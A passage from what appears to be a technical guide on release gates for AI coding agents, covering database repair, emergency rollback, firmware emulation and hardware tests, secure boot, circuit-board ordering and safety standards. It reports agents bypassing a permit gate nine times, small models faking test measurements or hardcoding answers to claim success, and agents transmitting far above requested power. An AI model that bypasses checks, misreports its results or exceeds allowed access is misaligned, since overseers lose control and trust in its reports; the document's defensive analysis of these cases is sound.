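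Rolling back the code stops further damage but repairs none of the 50 or 5,000 records. Restoring the database to its state before the release would remove them, but it would also discard all 250,000 readings from those 15 minutes, nearly all of them correct. A better repair goes record by record:

1. Stop the faulty version from writing, and keep its logs.
2. List every record it wrote. This is easy if each record includes the version that saved it, and may be impossible otherwise.
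3. Recalculate those readings from the raw sensor values, which the service must have kept.
4. Try the repair script on a copy of the data, then send it through the normal gates, because it is a new production change.
5. Find out what else used the bad readings. If a false temperature triggered an email to a customer, the team has to send a correction.

Rollback can fail too, if the new version saved data in a form that the old one can't read. Teams can test for this before the release by running the old version on data written by the new one. For changes that can't be undone, such as a transfer of money, the team needs to have a tested correction ready beforehand. Incorrect pages cached by other companies are a less obvious case, since they can remain there after the team fixes the original.

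### When the gate gets in the way

These precautions take time, and there is evidence that some approvals add delay without preventing failures. Before coding agents, many companies required a committee, called a change-approval board, to approve production changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim found in *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on surveys of software professionals, that approval by an outside manager or board was associated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with a lower rate of failed changes. The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, from the same line of research, again found no link between formal outside approval and fewer failures.

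These are correlations in survey answers, and some companies may have adopted boards because their systems were already fragile. Boards usually judge a description of a change, which is a poor way to find a bug. The results are therefore good evidence against adding a committee, but weak evidence against automated tests or requiring a second person to approve deleting a database. The results also predate agents, and the 2025 report in the series linked AI use to faster but less stable delivery, so there may now be more faults for gates to catch.

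Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a gate he built for the agents working on his live-music app. Each pull request needed a permit file that stated its scope and risk and pointed to proof of passing tests. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, and most of his fixes added instructions or optional scripts. One fix made every push fail, because the check changed a file and then rejected the push for containing a changed file.

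Once the gate worked as intended, it still let through a change that added a heart animation and made nearly every page of the app go blank. The tests checked the page only while it was loading, and it crashed after loading finished. Users were following a concert live, and a revert through the normal process would have taken about ten minutes to pass the same gate, so Meiklejohn rolled back three deployments directly in Railway. Afterward, he added a test that fails whenever a page crashes.

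This account covers one app and was written by its developer, who also designed the gate and approved its fixes. Still, he identifies two separate faults. The gate checked the paperwork but not whether the page worked, and it treated a rollback to a working version like a new change. Removing the gate would have fixed the second fault, but it would not have caught the crash.

The March 5 outage at Amazon points to the risk of skipping approval, though nobody has shown that the skipped process would have caught the error. For most changes, the evidence favors quick automated checks and a small first stage over more approvals. A second person's approval is worth the delay when the change could destroy data or reach every user at once.

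### An emergency path

A team needs a faster route for outages, and should build it before the first one. If the only fast route is an engineer's personal access, people will use that, and an agent may find the same credential. The limits below are suggestions, and a payments company might choose stricter ones:

| Action | Who decides | Before it takes effect | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a recent version or switch off a flag | The on-call engineer alone, or an automatic rule | The system confirms that the version ran in production recently and can read the current data | Review on the next working day |
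| Deploy a new fix | The on-call engineer and one other person | A clean build, a short set of tests that includes the failure, and a small first stage | All remaining tests and a full review within 24 hours |
| Work directly on production | A named engineer, with a second person's agreement | The system issues a credential that expires within an hour and alerts the team | A colleague reads the session log, and the system confirms that the credential no longer works |

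Restoring the old version, as in the first row, should take a minute or two. That version has already passed its gates, so nobody needs to open a pull request or rerun the full tests. If the old version has a known security hole, the on-call engineer can switch off the affected feature instead.

An agent can read logs, suggest a cause and draft a fix, but only a person or a fixed alarm can declare an emergency. Otherwise an agent blocked by a failing test could label its own work urgent. The emergency path never lets anyone delete backups or shorten a deletion delay. Erasing data is rarely the quickest way to restore a service, and a person under pressure can pick the wrong volume as easily as an agent can.

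The deployment system records each action automatically, including the time, person, reason, digest and any waived checks. The record goes to a store that neither the agent nor the on-call engineer can edit.

The rollback path also has to work when other systems are down. Tallam's design blocks any action that its controls cannot confirm. That is a sensible default for a release, but it could prevent a rollback if the policy service is also down. The deployment system should keep a local list of recent good versions and a local log that it later copies to the main record.

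Teams should regularly rehearse and time a rollback, and count how often people use the emergency path. If engineers declare several emergencies a month for ordinary fixes, the normal path is probably too slow, and speeding it up will do more good than telling them to stop.

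## Releasing firmware to devices

A web service can usually return to its old version within minutes. Firmware runs on devices in other people's homes, cars and factories, and if an update stops a device from starting or reaching the network, someone may have to repair it by hand. More checking therefore has to happen before release, and the device needs a way to recover without help.

### Code that compiles for the wrong board

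A compiler produces instructions for one kind of processor and has almost no information about the circuit around it. Programmers supply those facts in the code and its settings, and the build usually succeeds even if they are wrong. Koch lists several such mistakes, which could affect the temperature sensor as follows:

- Firmware for the old board waits for the sensor's signal on the wrong pin and keeps reporting the last temperature it read.
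- The chip turns a voltage into a number from 0 to 4,095, but the code assumes a maximum of 1,023. Every voltage comes out four times too high.
- The build prepares the image to run from one memory address, but the device stores it at another. The device crashes as it starts.

Timing errors can be just as hard to notice. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless tag whose timer is off by half a percent. The tag's code compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects its packets.

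These failures are common in agents' work. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 598 firmware tasks with only the compiler's messages for feedback. The agents' firmware compiled in 99.7% of runs, but 19.9% of the firmware that compiled failed when it ran. On the hardest platform, the weakest models failed about 73% of the time.

### Testing on emulated devices

An emulator imitates a processor in software, so a team can run firmware without the board. EmbedGym uses one to run the same binary that an engineer would flash onto a device. It connects the emulated processor to software models of 41 parts, including sensors and displays, and to an electrical circuit simulator. An agent can set a temperature or press a button at a chosen millisecond, then read the pins, the screen and the messages the firmware prints.

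Each model attempted every task at three levels of access, for a total of 14,352 runs. Hidden tests changed the inputs on a schedule and checked how the hardware responded.

| What the agent could use | Firmware that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% |
| Compiler messages and the running firmware's printed output | 80.8% |
| Both, plus control of the inputs and a view of the hardware | 89.1% |

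Printed output alone hardly helped. Agents used it to fix 7.1% of attempts but broke another 6.1%. In one task, the firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is also the normal reading indoors, so the printed output looked fine. The agent found the bug once it could set the ultraviolet level to 1,500 and saw that the reading was still zero.

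Access to good tests can matter more than the price of the model. The small model GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of tasks when it could control the inputs, about the same as Grok 4.6 did with only compiler messages, and it cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

A gate should not rely on the agent's own test session. In 43% of the runs that still failed with full access, the agent had already received output that showed the bug. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs. Weak acceptance rules make this worse. Zhao and colleagues examined firmware accepted under the rules of two earlier systems, one requiring only a successful build and the other checking the firmware's own printed messages. They found that 25–39% of the accepted firmware was broken, depending on the rule and the board.

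García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) used another benchmark to look more closely at how well agents test their own firmware. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, they gave seven models five control tasks on an emulated ESP32, a cheap, widely used microcontroller (a small processor with its own memory). The firmware controlled simulated equipment, such as a tank and pump or a pressure vessel with a door. Each model tried each task three times in each of four feedback settings, for 420 runs.

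In the main setting, the agent received a written description, wrote its own tests and submitted once. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs. Qwen3.5-27B, the best locally run model, passed nine.

Across all seven models, agents passed 39 of 105 runs when they could test their work, 37 of 105 when they had to submit without the testing tools, and 56 when they received detailed results from the hidden tests and could resubmit. These models are no longer current, and several were small, but their failures are instructive. For the tank, the pump had to start below a level of 30, stop above 80, and keep its previous state in between. An agent could test a low level and a high one, see both pass, and miss a mistake in the middle band or in what happened when the sensor stopped reporting.

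### What emulation misses

An emulator reproduces only what someone has modeled. In the ESP32 benchmark, sensors and pumps exchange lines of text with the firmware, so a wrong pin or a badly scaled voltage cannot cause a failure. The tasks also leave out power management and interrupt-heavy firmware. EmbedGym covers pins, voltages and many interrupts, but a weak battery, electrical noise or a crowded radio channel can still cause faults that no model predicts.

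EmbedGym compared its emulator with physical boards using 60 firmware images, half of which had passed in the emulator. The results agreed for 59 images, including all 30 that had passed. That is impressive, but with only 30 such images tested, the true failure rate on real boards for images that pass in the emulator could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

The emulator and the physical board gave different results in one case, which involved a compass chip. According to its data sheet, the chip holds its readings until the firmware has read all three axes. The agent's firmware read only two, so it froze in the emulator. It worked on the physical board because that board had a clone of the chip without this requirement. A team that tested only on that board might have shipped the firmware to customers whose devices contained the original chip.

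### Testing on real hardware

A hardware-in-the-loop test runs firmware on the real device, or on real components wired to a simulator, and measures what happens. LoopHIL lets an agent run these tests on radio links. It connects the agent to a transmitter, a receiver and a small tag, and to instruments that measure the radio signal and the tag's output pin and power use.

Six models each attempted four tasks, once with the vendor's ordinary coding agent and once through LoopHIL. The easiest task was to transmit a plain radio signal. In the hardest, the tag had to send data by switching its antenna to reflect that signal, and a commercial receiver had to decode 500 packets. Shah and colleagues also repeated the hardest task with the added goal of reducing the tag's power use.

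| Result | Ordinary agent | Agent with LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, all four tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Completed, hardest task | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Completed, hardest task with the power goal | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Unsupported claims of success, all four tasks | 7 | 4 |

The ordinary agents had the same hardware attached as LoopHIL, so the improvement came from what LoopHIL added: tested tools for each device, written advice from experts, and a fixed series of checks that stops at the first failure and identifies the device responsible. The paper's summary instead attributes the improvement to hardware in the loop. The exact percentages are uncertain because there was only one attempt per model and task, but LoopHIL never failed a task that the same model had completed without it.

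All the unsupported claims in the four main tasks came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of their code contained the expected answer, and some generated a "measurement" in software. The researchers caught this by decoding the recorded signal themselves and checking that the radio had captured it.

The power goal caused failures for a different reason. Each change to save power could shift the tag's timing, and LoopHIL's receiver tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial one did. Firmware could therefore pass the built-in checks and still fail with the receiver a customer would use. The extra work also used up time. A team should repeat the full test after every optimization, using the parts it sells.

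Hardware tests can themselves cause harm. On the simplest task, ordinary agents transmitted at up to about 80 times the requested power. LoopHIL checks each command against limits in its code, and every run that used it transmitted at the requested power. But some of those checks depend on what the firmware reports about itself, so faulty firmware might still exceed a limit. A shielded box and a power supply with a fixed current limit work regardless of what the code does.

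### The gates in order

A firmware release could pass through these gates:

1. Build the image on a system the agent does not control. Record the commit, board revision, compiler version and options, settings and memory layout alongside the image's digest, in a signed attestation if possible.
2. Run that exact image in an emulator with inputs the agent did not choose, including missing sensors and late messages.
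3. Flash it to each board revision that customers own, on a test rig with enforced limits on current, voltage and radio power. Record the rig and the digest of the image on the device.
4. Test the update process from every firmware version still in use. Cut the power partway through. Install an image that crashes on purpose, and confirm that the device returns to the old one. Then try an image with a bad signature and an old version with a known security hole, both of which the device should refuse.
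5. Sign the image for production once the evidence and approvals are complete.
6. Offer the update to a small group of devices, then to larger ones.

The fourth gate needs a signed image before the production signature exists. Teams can sign this image with a separate development key that only test devices accept. An agent can then flash test boards freely without being able to produce an image that a customer's device would run.

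Staged release works less well for firmware than for an online service. A device left in a drawer may install the update a year later, and the team cannot roll back a device while it is offline. The team can stop offering a bad image, but any device that already has it must recover on its own or download a repair.

### Who can instruct the signing system

Devices accept any firmware image with a valid signature from the right private key, so anyone who can use that key can replace the firmware on every device that trusts it. Companies often keep such keys in a hardware security module, which signs data without revealing the key. This prevents theft, but an agent that can send the module a signing request can still get a valid signature. The signing system then becomes a confused deputy, like a deployment system that deletes a database at any agent's request.

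A bad signature is also harder to take back than a bad deployment. A server platform can look up the current policy each time a program starts, but a device in a customer's house may check only the signature and a few numbers stored in its memory. The public key for checking signatures is often part of the device's startup program, which many manufacturers avoid updating remotely because a failed update can leave the device unable to start.

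The signing system should therefore take its instructions from the release gate. The agent can propose an image, but it cannot send the signer a file or a command. When the gate has the required evidence and approvals, it sends the signer the image's digest. The signer fetches the matching image from protected storage, confirms that the approval is still valid, signs the image once and records the signing. As in a production release, the approval comes through a channel the agent cannot reach. It covers only signing, so the team can still hold back a signed image if a late test fails.

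### How a device checks an update

The device provides the rest of the protection. When it starts, it first runs a small program called a bootloader. With secure boot, the bootloader starts only firmware that has a valid signature. MCUboot is an open-source bootloader for microcontrollers. It is the default in Trusted Firmware-M, a widely used set of security software for Arm chips, according to that project's *Secure boot* documentation.

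In the usual arrangement that MCUboot's *Bootloader* describes, the device's memory has a primary slot for the firmware it runs and a secondary slot for an update. An update goes like this:

1. The running firmware downloads the new image into the secondary slot and restarts the device.
2. MCUboot computes the image's hash (the same kind of fingerprint as a digest) and compares it with the one stored in the image. It then checks the signature against the public keys it holds.
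3. It swaps the two images and starts the new one on trial. It records its progress during the swap, so it can finish the job if the power fails.
4. The new firmware tests itself and marks itself as good.
5. If the firmware never does so, for example because it crashed, MCUboot swaps the old image back at the next restart.

The hash covers the program and its protected settings but not the signature. An image signed with the development key therefore has the same hash as the same image signed with the production key, so a team can confirm that it is shipping what it tested.

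In the self-test in the fourth step, the new firmware should confirm that it can read its sensors and reach the update server before it marks itself as good. If it marks itself as good as soon as it starts, the device is protected only from immediate crashes. The server check matters because a device that cannot download anything cannot receive a repair. Swapping back to the old image doesn't undo changes the new firmware made to stored data.

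Because the signatures on old versions remain valid, an attacker could also install a genuine image with a known security hole on an updated device. MCUboot can prevent this with a security counter, a number in the signed image that it compares with one in protected hardware. Suppose version 1.5 fixes a hole in version 1.4, and the team raises the counter from 6 to 7. Once the device has recorded the 7, it rejects version 1.4. If version 1.6 also has counter 7, the device can still go back from 1.6 to 1.5. The update tests should confirm that the device records a higher number only after the new firmware passes its self-test. Otherwise, the device could reject the old version it needs if the new one fails.

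A team makes several choices when it builds the bootloader, and a careless one can remove much of this protection:

- Signature checking is a build option. Without it, MCUboot checks only the hash, which anyone can compute for a malicious image.
- MCUboot can check the signature on every start or only during updates. As the Zephyr Project, which develops an operating system for small devices, explains, checking only during updates makes starting faster but no longer verifies the firmware already on the device.
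- MCUboot can overwrite the old image instead of swapping. This is simpler, but there is nothing to fall back on if the new image fails.
- A simpler protection against old versions compares version numbers, but it works only in overwrite mode. A team that wants both automatic recovery and this protection needs the hardware counter.

An agent that can edit these settings could weaken every future device with a one-line change, so a person should always review such changes. The bootloader can also have bugs. MCUboot's notes for version 2.5.0, still a release candidate in November 2026, describe a faulty address check on some Arm processors. The check could accept an image built for the wrong memory address, or reject and erase a valid update.

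### Software updates in vehicles

For vehicles, regulators set rules for the update process. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* took effect in January 2021. It treats a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so it can apply even when an agent edits a single value.

In many countries, a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle model until an authority has approved its design, a step called type approval. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that the regulation is meant to keep a vehicle's software in line with that approval. Without such a rule, an update could change how a car steers or brakes after approval.

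The manufacturer needs a software update management system, meaning documented processes for preparing and delivering updates. The UK's approval authority audits these processes and interviews the people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The vehicle has to meet requirements as well, which the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) summarizes. It must protect updates against tampering and let people read its software identification numbers. For over-the-air updates, it must also:

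- start only if it has enough power and can carry out the update safely
- restore its functions if the update fails
- tell the user about each update and when it is complete

A bootloader like MCUboot can help with tampering and recovery, but other software has to check the battery and whether the car is moving.

The identification number, called RXSWIN, links software to the UN regulation that governs it. Authorities can use it to check whether a function's software is approved, as the testing company UL explains. New provisions on these numbers became binding on June 4, 2026, for countries that apply the regulation, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Since July 7, 2026, the regulation has also covered new complete vehicles of already approved types in the EU, if the manufacturer uses updates to change approved characteristics after registration.

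These duties fall on the manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. An audit can show that a company has a sound process, but not that a particular update works. Many other connected products sold in the EU come under the Cyber Resilience Act instead.

### A thousand updates without a failure

Suppose a company has a million temperature devices. It updates 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

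*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup> ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If no device fails in the first stage, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of devices in that stage. For 1,000 devices, the bound is 0.3%, so an update to a fleet of one million could cause up to about 3,000 failures, though the true number could be zero.

| Devices updated without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million devices |
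|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

To limit the plausible number of failures to ten, the company would have to update about 300,000 devices, nearly a third of the fleet, without a failure. A small first stage catches common faults well but cannot rule out rare ones.

The calculation also assumes that the first devices updated resemble the rest. Companies often start with employees' devices, which tend to be new and have good connections. If 20,000 customers have an older board revision and none of them is in the first group, the update could disable all 20,000 devices despite the apparent limit of 3,000. Even a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing a variant that only 1,000 customers own. The company should include some devices of every board revision, chip supplier and earlier firmware version in the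 first group.

A device that no longer starts sends no error report, so the company should count how many devices report running the new version and investigate any that don't. Some faults take weeks to appear. Firmware often keeps time by counting milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the code handles that badly, every device could pass a two-day rollout stage and fail seven weeks later.

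How long to wait and how many devices to include depend on what happens to a device when the update fails. If the devices return to the old firmware automatically, 3,000 failures leave 3,000 customers without the new feature. If the devices stop working, the company has to repair or replace them all, so it should update far fewer devices at a time.

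## Sending circuit boards and other parts to manufacture

A team can often fix bad firmware with another update, but an update can't move a misplaced copper trace on a circuit board. Fixing the trace may require a respin, which means ordering a corrected version of the board. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) write in *DRCY* that a respin typically costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes a delay of weeks to months.

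### From schematic to production

Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce (2025), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, describe the life of a board. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Engineers turn the requirements into a schematic. Each connection between component pins is a net, and the full list of nets is the netlist.
2. They lay out the board by placing the components and then routing the nets as copper traces. Where a trace has to change layers, it goes through a plated hole called a via.
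3. Design software exports the manufacturing files, and the team places an order.
4. A factory makes the bare boards and tests them, for example with moving probes that confirm which points connect.
5. An assembler solders on the components, then inspects the result with cameras or X-rays.
6. Engineers power up the first boards, install firmware and test the product against its requirements. If everything works, the production run follows.

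Different companies often carry out these steps, and an error becomes more expensive at each one. Correcting a net in the schematic takes minutes. If the team finds the error after ordering, it pays for boards and components it can't use, then waits for the factory and the assembler again. Some defects get through every step. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the 2025 recall of Medtronic ventilators with failing capacitors on a board, and a Ford recall over a board that could short-circuit and overheat.

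### A board that passes its checks and still doesn't work

Design software runs two main automatic checks. An electrical rule check (ERC) examines the schematic for faults such as unconnected pins, shorted nets and two outputs driving the same wire. A design rule check (DRC) examines the layout for traces that are too thin, copper that is too close together and holes of the wrong size.

Neither check compares the circuit with the component makers' instructions. Dumont and colleagues give the example of a processor's nRESET pin, which restarts the chip when the pin's voltage goes low. An ERC can confirm that the pin connects to something, but not that it connects to the reset circuit specified in the datasheet. If an agent connects the pin to a battery monitor whose output stays low while the battery is healthy, the ERC passes because one output drives one input, and the DRC passes because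 the trace has the right width and spacing. Even if the factory builds the board exactly as designed, the processor never starts because the monitor holds it in reset.

*SchGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often schematics can pass a rule check without working. The researchers trained models to write schematics as short programs and had experts judge whether the circuits would function. One test version was deliberately handicapped by having it draw wires by coordinates instead of naming the pins to connect. Its designs ran and passed the ERC without critical errors 97.6% of the time, but the experts judged only 12.0% of them functional. The experts judged far more of the full system's designs functional, although those designs did slightly worse on the rule check.

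Three other kinds of review can find what the rule checks miss:

- **Datasheet review** compares each pin with the maker's documentation. It can find the reset fault, a 1.8-volt input connected to 3.3 volts, or a schematic symbol with its pins numbered in the wrong order.
- **Simulation** calculates voltages and currents over time, for example to see whether the power supply sags when a radio starts transmitting. Someone has to supply accurate component models and choose the inputs, so a simulation covers only the situations they thought of.
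- **Independent engineering review** can question the design itself. An engineer may notice that the temperature sensor sits beside a hot voltage regulator, or that the connector won't fit the case.

If a day of independent review costs $1,500 and a respin costs $30,000, the review needs to prevent one respin in every 20 boards to pay for itself, before counting the weeks saved.

### What board design agents can do

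Agents can now do much of the work between a written request and a routed board. The table lists the main results, but the tasks and checkers differ too much to rank them.

| System | Task | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBSchemaGen | Produce a schematic from a description | Fixed rules in five layers | With GPT-5.4, 94.0% on 62 hand-written tasks and 79.3% on 165 from open-source designs |
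| SchGen | Produce a schematic from a description | ERC, then experts | 96.0% passed the ERC; experts judged 82.6% functional |
| PCBRouteAgent | Route a board with components already in place | KiCad, an open-source design program | No errors on 128 of 128 synthetic boards, 94 of 99 small real ones, 10 of 10 medium and 4 of 10 large |
| DRCY | Review a schematic against datasheets | Engineers read its comments | No published detection or false-alarm rate |

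**Schematics.** *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model facts from component datasheets and up to four attempts at a schematic. Five layers of checks cover basic electrical errors, each pin's role, the usual requirements for each type of component, the circuit's overall shape and its power connections. After each failed attempt, the model receives a list of errors that identifies the pins involved. An electrical rules check (ERC) alone would have accepted 10 to 13 percentage points more designs.

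Zou and colleagues also had engineers label 300 designs without seeing the checker's verdicts. The engineers disagreed with 6.7% of its acceptances and 2.7% of its rejections. Although only 6.7% of accepted designs were wrong, the share of wrong designs that are accepted can be much higher. If the same rates hold for GPT-5.4 on the hand-written tasks, the checker would accept 940 of 1,000 designs, including about 63 wrong ones, and reject 60, including about 58 wrong ones. It would therefore accept roughly half of the wrong designs. This is expected when a model can revise its work until it passes the checker, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the checker can't detect.

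Without the datasheet facts, the pass rate of Gemma-4-31B, an open model, fell from 47.1% to 2.0% on the hardest of the hand-written tasks. In *Agentic Agile-V*, Koch (2026) lists datasheet excerpts among the things an agent needs before it starts hardware work, along with the board revision, pin assignments, clocks and communication protocols.

SchGen's ERC pass rate fell to 90.7% and its functional rate to 71.6% on designs from outside its training source. Its extra training may matter less than its format, since Claude Sonnet 5 reached 78.4% on the main test with the same format and no extra training. The experts included some of the paper's authors. Luo and colleagues state that qualified engineers must review generated designs before anyone fabricates or uses them.

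**Routing.** *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a model and a conventional router. Simple rules produce the initial plan, and KiCad's router draws the traces. When a connection fails, the model receives images of the board and a report of the obstacle, then revises the order, the path or the layer changes. The results in the table are for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a model's revisions, none of the medium or large boards passed.

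The best competing router passed 64% of the medium boards and 30% of the large ones. Each group had only ten boards, so even after ten passes out of ten, the true failure rate on medium boards could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. On the large boards, the agent made 94.9% of the connections on average but finished only four of the ten boards. One of the human designs for those ten boards also failed the check.

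KiCad's check, like any rule check, can miss faults that its rules don't cover. On a board with a USB port, PCBRouteAgent made all 55 connections but routed the port's two data lines separately. These lines carry opposite versions of one signal and should run side by side, because differences between their paths can corrupt fast data. The agent had no representation of the relationship between the two lines.

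**Design review.** DRCY, a product of the hardware collaboration company AllSpice, automates datasheet review. One agent divides the schematic into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator and its surrounding parts. Other agents find the datasheets and extract the relevant facts, and a critic scores each extraction and can have the system look for a better source. Several reviewer agents then examine each group separately, and another agent reconciles their findings. The system posts comments on the design. Reviewing a ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes.

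Repeating the review should reduce random mistakes. But the reviewers all receive the same extracted facts, so an extraction error can mislead them all. Dumont and colleagues, who work for AllSpice, report that large companies use DRCY. That shows demand but not how many faults DRCY misses. A company considering it could plant wrong connections in finished designs known to work and count how many DRCY finds.

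Each of these systems also depends on the step before it. PCBRouteAgent will route a reset connection even if it is wrong. Zou and colleagues took one generated schematic, for a 5,000-watt power converter, to a fabricated prototype, but their system did not handle the layout or later engineering.

### What chip designers check at each handoff

Chip design has the same problem, and its checks between stages are more developed. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, survey 115 agent systems, nearly all for chips, by what each one hands to the next tool or engineer. Their main principle is that the receiver decides whether to accept the work, and success on the producer's side is not enough. The handoffs look roughly like this:

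| Handoff | What the receiver checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification to hardware code | The code compiles and behaves correctly in simulation | Requirements missing from the specification |
| Ordinary C or C++ to hardware code | The conversion succeeds, and both versions behave the same | Behavior that the comparison didn't exercise |
| Netlist to optimized netlist | A tool proves the two logically equivalent | Errors already in the original |
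| Netlist to layout | Legal placement, complete routing, timing | Effects that appear only in the finished layout |
| Layout to manufacture | Design rules, a match with the schematic, and simulation with the electrical effects of the real wiring | The intended function, if no earlier check covered it |

The receiver also has to check the supporting files, because a correct netlist with an outdated timing file can still produce a chip that is too slow.

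The survey found that 91 of the 115 systems report results from a checker, but only five use an independent reference, such as an existing test suite or a trusted model of the design. Without one, an agent that misreads the specification can write tests that repeat the mistake, as can happen in software. Generated tests can also be weak. The test programs from one system, PRO-V-R1, were functionally correct 57.7% of the time and reliably detected faults 34.0% of the time, though both rates were better than the baseline's.

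A board factory is also a receiver, but its acceptance normally means only that it can make the board. It has no way of knowing whether the nRESET pin should be connected elsewhere.

### The gate for ordering

Koch blocks fabrication until an engineer with the required authority has approved the exact manufacturing package. In practice, a team could do it like this:

1. The team freezes the schematic, layout and parts list in one commit. A system outside the agent's control exports the package from that commit.
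2. The package holds everything that determines the product: the copper layers, drill files, parts list with exact part numbers, component positions, and the board stack-up, meaning the order, thickness and material of the layers. It also includes any choices that someone would otherwise type into the factory's website, such as the surface finish.
3. The system stores the package as one archive and computes a single digest for it. The rule-check reports and the reviews all refer to that digest.
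4. An engineer who neither designed the board nor directed the agent approves it. The request shows the changes since the last revision, the quantity and the price.
5. A separate ordering system holds the factory account and the means of payment. It recomputes the digest, confirms that the approval is still valid and sends the stored archive.

The agent can prepare the package and ask for a price, but it cannot place the order, even indirectly through a browser already logged in to the factory's website, for example.

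The single digest prevents mismatched sets of files. Suppose someone exports the copper layers from revision B but forgets to export the drill files again, leaving those from revision A. Each file is valid by itself and may have passed a check, but some holes will miss their pads. The ordering system should send the stored archive instead of exporting a new one, because exported files often contain the time of export, which changes the digest even if the design is the same.

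A factory may also propose a different spacing, or an assembler may offer a substitute for an out-of-stock component. The substitute may have the same shape but a different pin order, so any accepted change goes into a new package with a new digest and a new approval.

Koch treats releasing the design, buying components, submitting the board for fabrication and releasing it for assembly as separate effects. A team can therefore approve a design without committing any money, or order five prototypes without authorizing 10,000 boards.

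### First-article inspection

A first article is an early unit from the production process. The manufacturer inspects it against every requirement in the drawings and specifications before continuing the run. A first article differs from a prototype, which engineers may have built by hand or at another factory. For a board, the inspector confirms the part numbers, each component's orientation, the dimensions and the solder joints, and usually runs an electrical test.

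In aerospace, SAE International's AS9102 standard governs first article inspection. It requires records of the part and its components, the materials and special processes, and every design characteristic with its measured result. The manufacturer must repeat all or part of the inspection after two years without production, or after a change to the design, supplier, process or location that could affect the part. The standard also covers machined parts. A change to a machine's control program can also require a new inspection, so an agent that edits a milling program could trigger one without changing the drawing.

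No single standard requires first-article inspection for all electronics. Where none does, the contract usually sets the terms, often citing IPC-A-610, an industry standard for acceptable soldering and assembly.

The inspection shows that the factory built what the package describes. A board with the wrong reset circuit could pass a purely physical inspection, because every part is where the drawing specifies. The team therefore also has to run the product's firmware on the first article and test what the product does. Testing continues during production because one good unit is weak evidence of how many of the next 10,000 will have a bad solder joint.

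### The temperature sensor through three gates

In Koch's example, adding the temperature sensor to the product requires three separate authorizations:

- **Fabrication.** The evidence covers the chosen sensor, its address on the data bus, its supply voltage, its interrupt connection, the pattern of pads it solders to and the manufacturing package. The team ties all of it to the digest of one board revision.
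- **Firmware release.** The build uses the approved pin assignments for that revision. The test results and the signed image are tied to the digest of the program and to the versions of the tools that built it.
- **Software deployment.** The API's data format and its tests are tied to the version of the protocol the firmware uses to send readings.

Nobody can test the firmware on a board until the board has been made. A sensible sequence is therefore to authorize a few prototypes once the design reviews are complete, test the firmware on them, and only then authorize the production run and the firmware release.

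Now take the board revision that moves the interrupt line to another pin. Applied to the whole product, Koch's rules on stale evidence give something like this:

| Evidence or approval | After the pin moves |
|---|---|
| Approval of the requirement to report temperature | Still valid |
| Rule checks and electrical review of the board | Repeat for the new revision |
| Approval of the manufacturing package | Stale, because the digest has changed |
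| First-article inspection | Repeat at least the affected parts |
| Firmware tests of pin assignments, and tests on real hardware | Repeat on the new board |
| Tests of the formula that converts readings to degrees | Still valid if the formula, compiler and settings are the same |
| API format and its tests | Still valid if the firmware sends the same messages |

The last two rows depend on a complete list of what each test relies on. For example, if the new pin shares a timer with the code that sends readings, the change could delay messages to the API, even though nobody edited that code.

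The old evidence remains valid for the old boards, which customers may keep for years. From then on, the company has two board revisions that need different firmware. A device running firmware meant for the other revision can report an outdated temperature, even if the image is correctly signed. The firmware authorization therefore has to specify the board revision, and each device should reject images meant for the other revision.

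## What safety-critical product standards require

A company that sells a household temperature sensor can largely decide how strict its gates are. If the same sensor goes into an aircraft engine, a car's battery pack, a chemical reactor or a hospital incubator, outsiders examine the evidence, and a standard sets out what it must cover.

| Field | Main software standard | Levels, least to most strict | What sets the level |
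|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C (2011) | E to A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it |
| Cars | ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Industrial systems | IEC 61508, second edition (2010) | SIL 1 to 4 | How far the system has to reduce a risk |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Class A to C | The injury a failure could cause |

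The letters are easy to misread because level A is the strictest for aircraft, while class A is the most lenient for medical devices. QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

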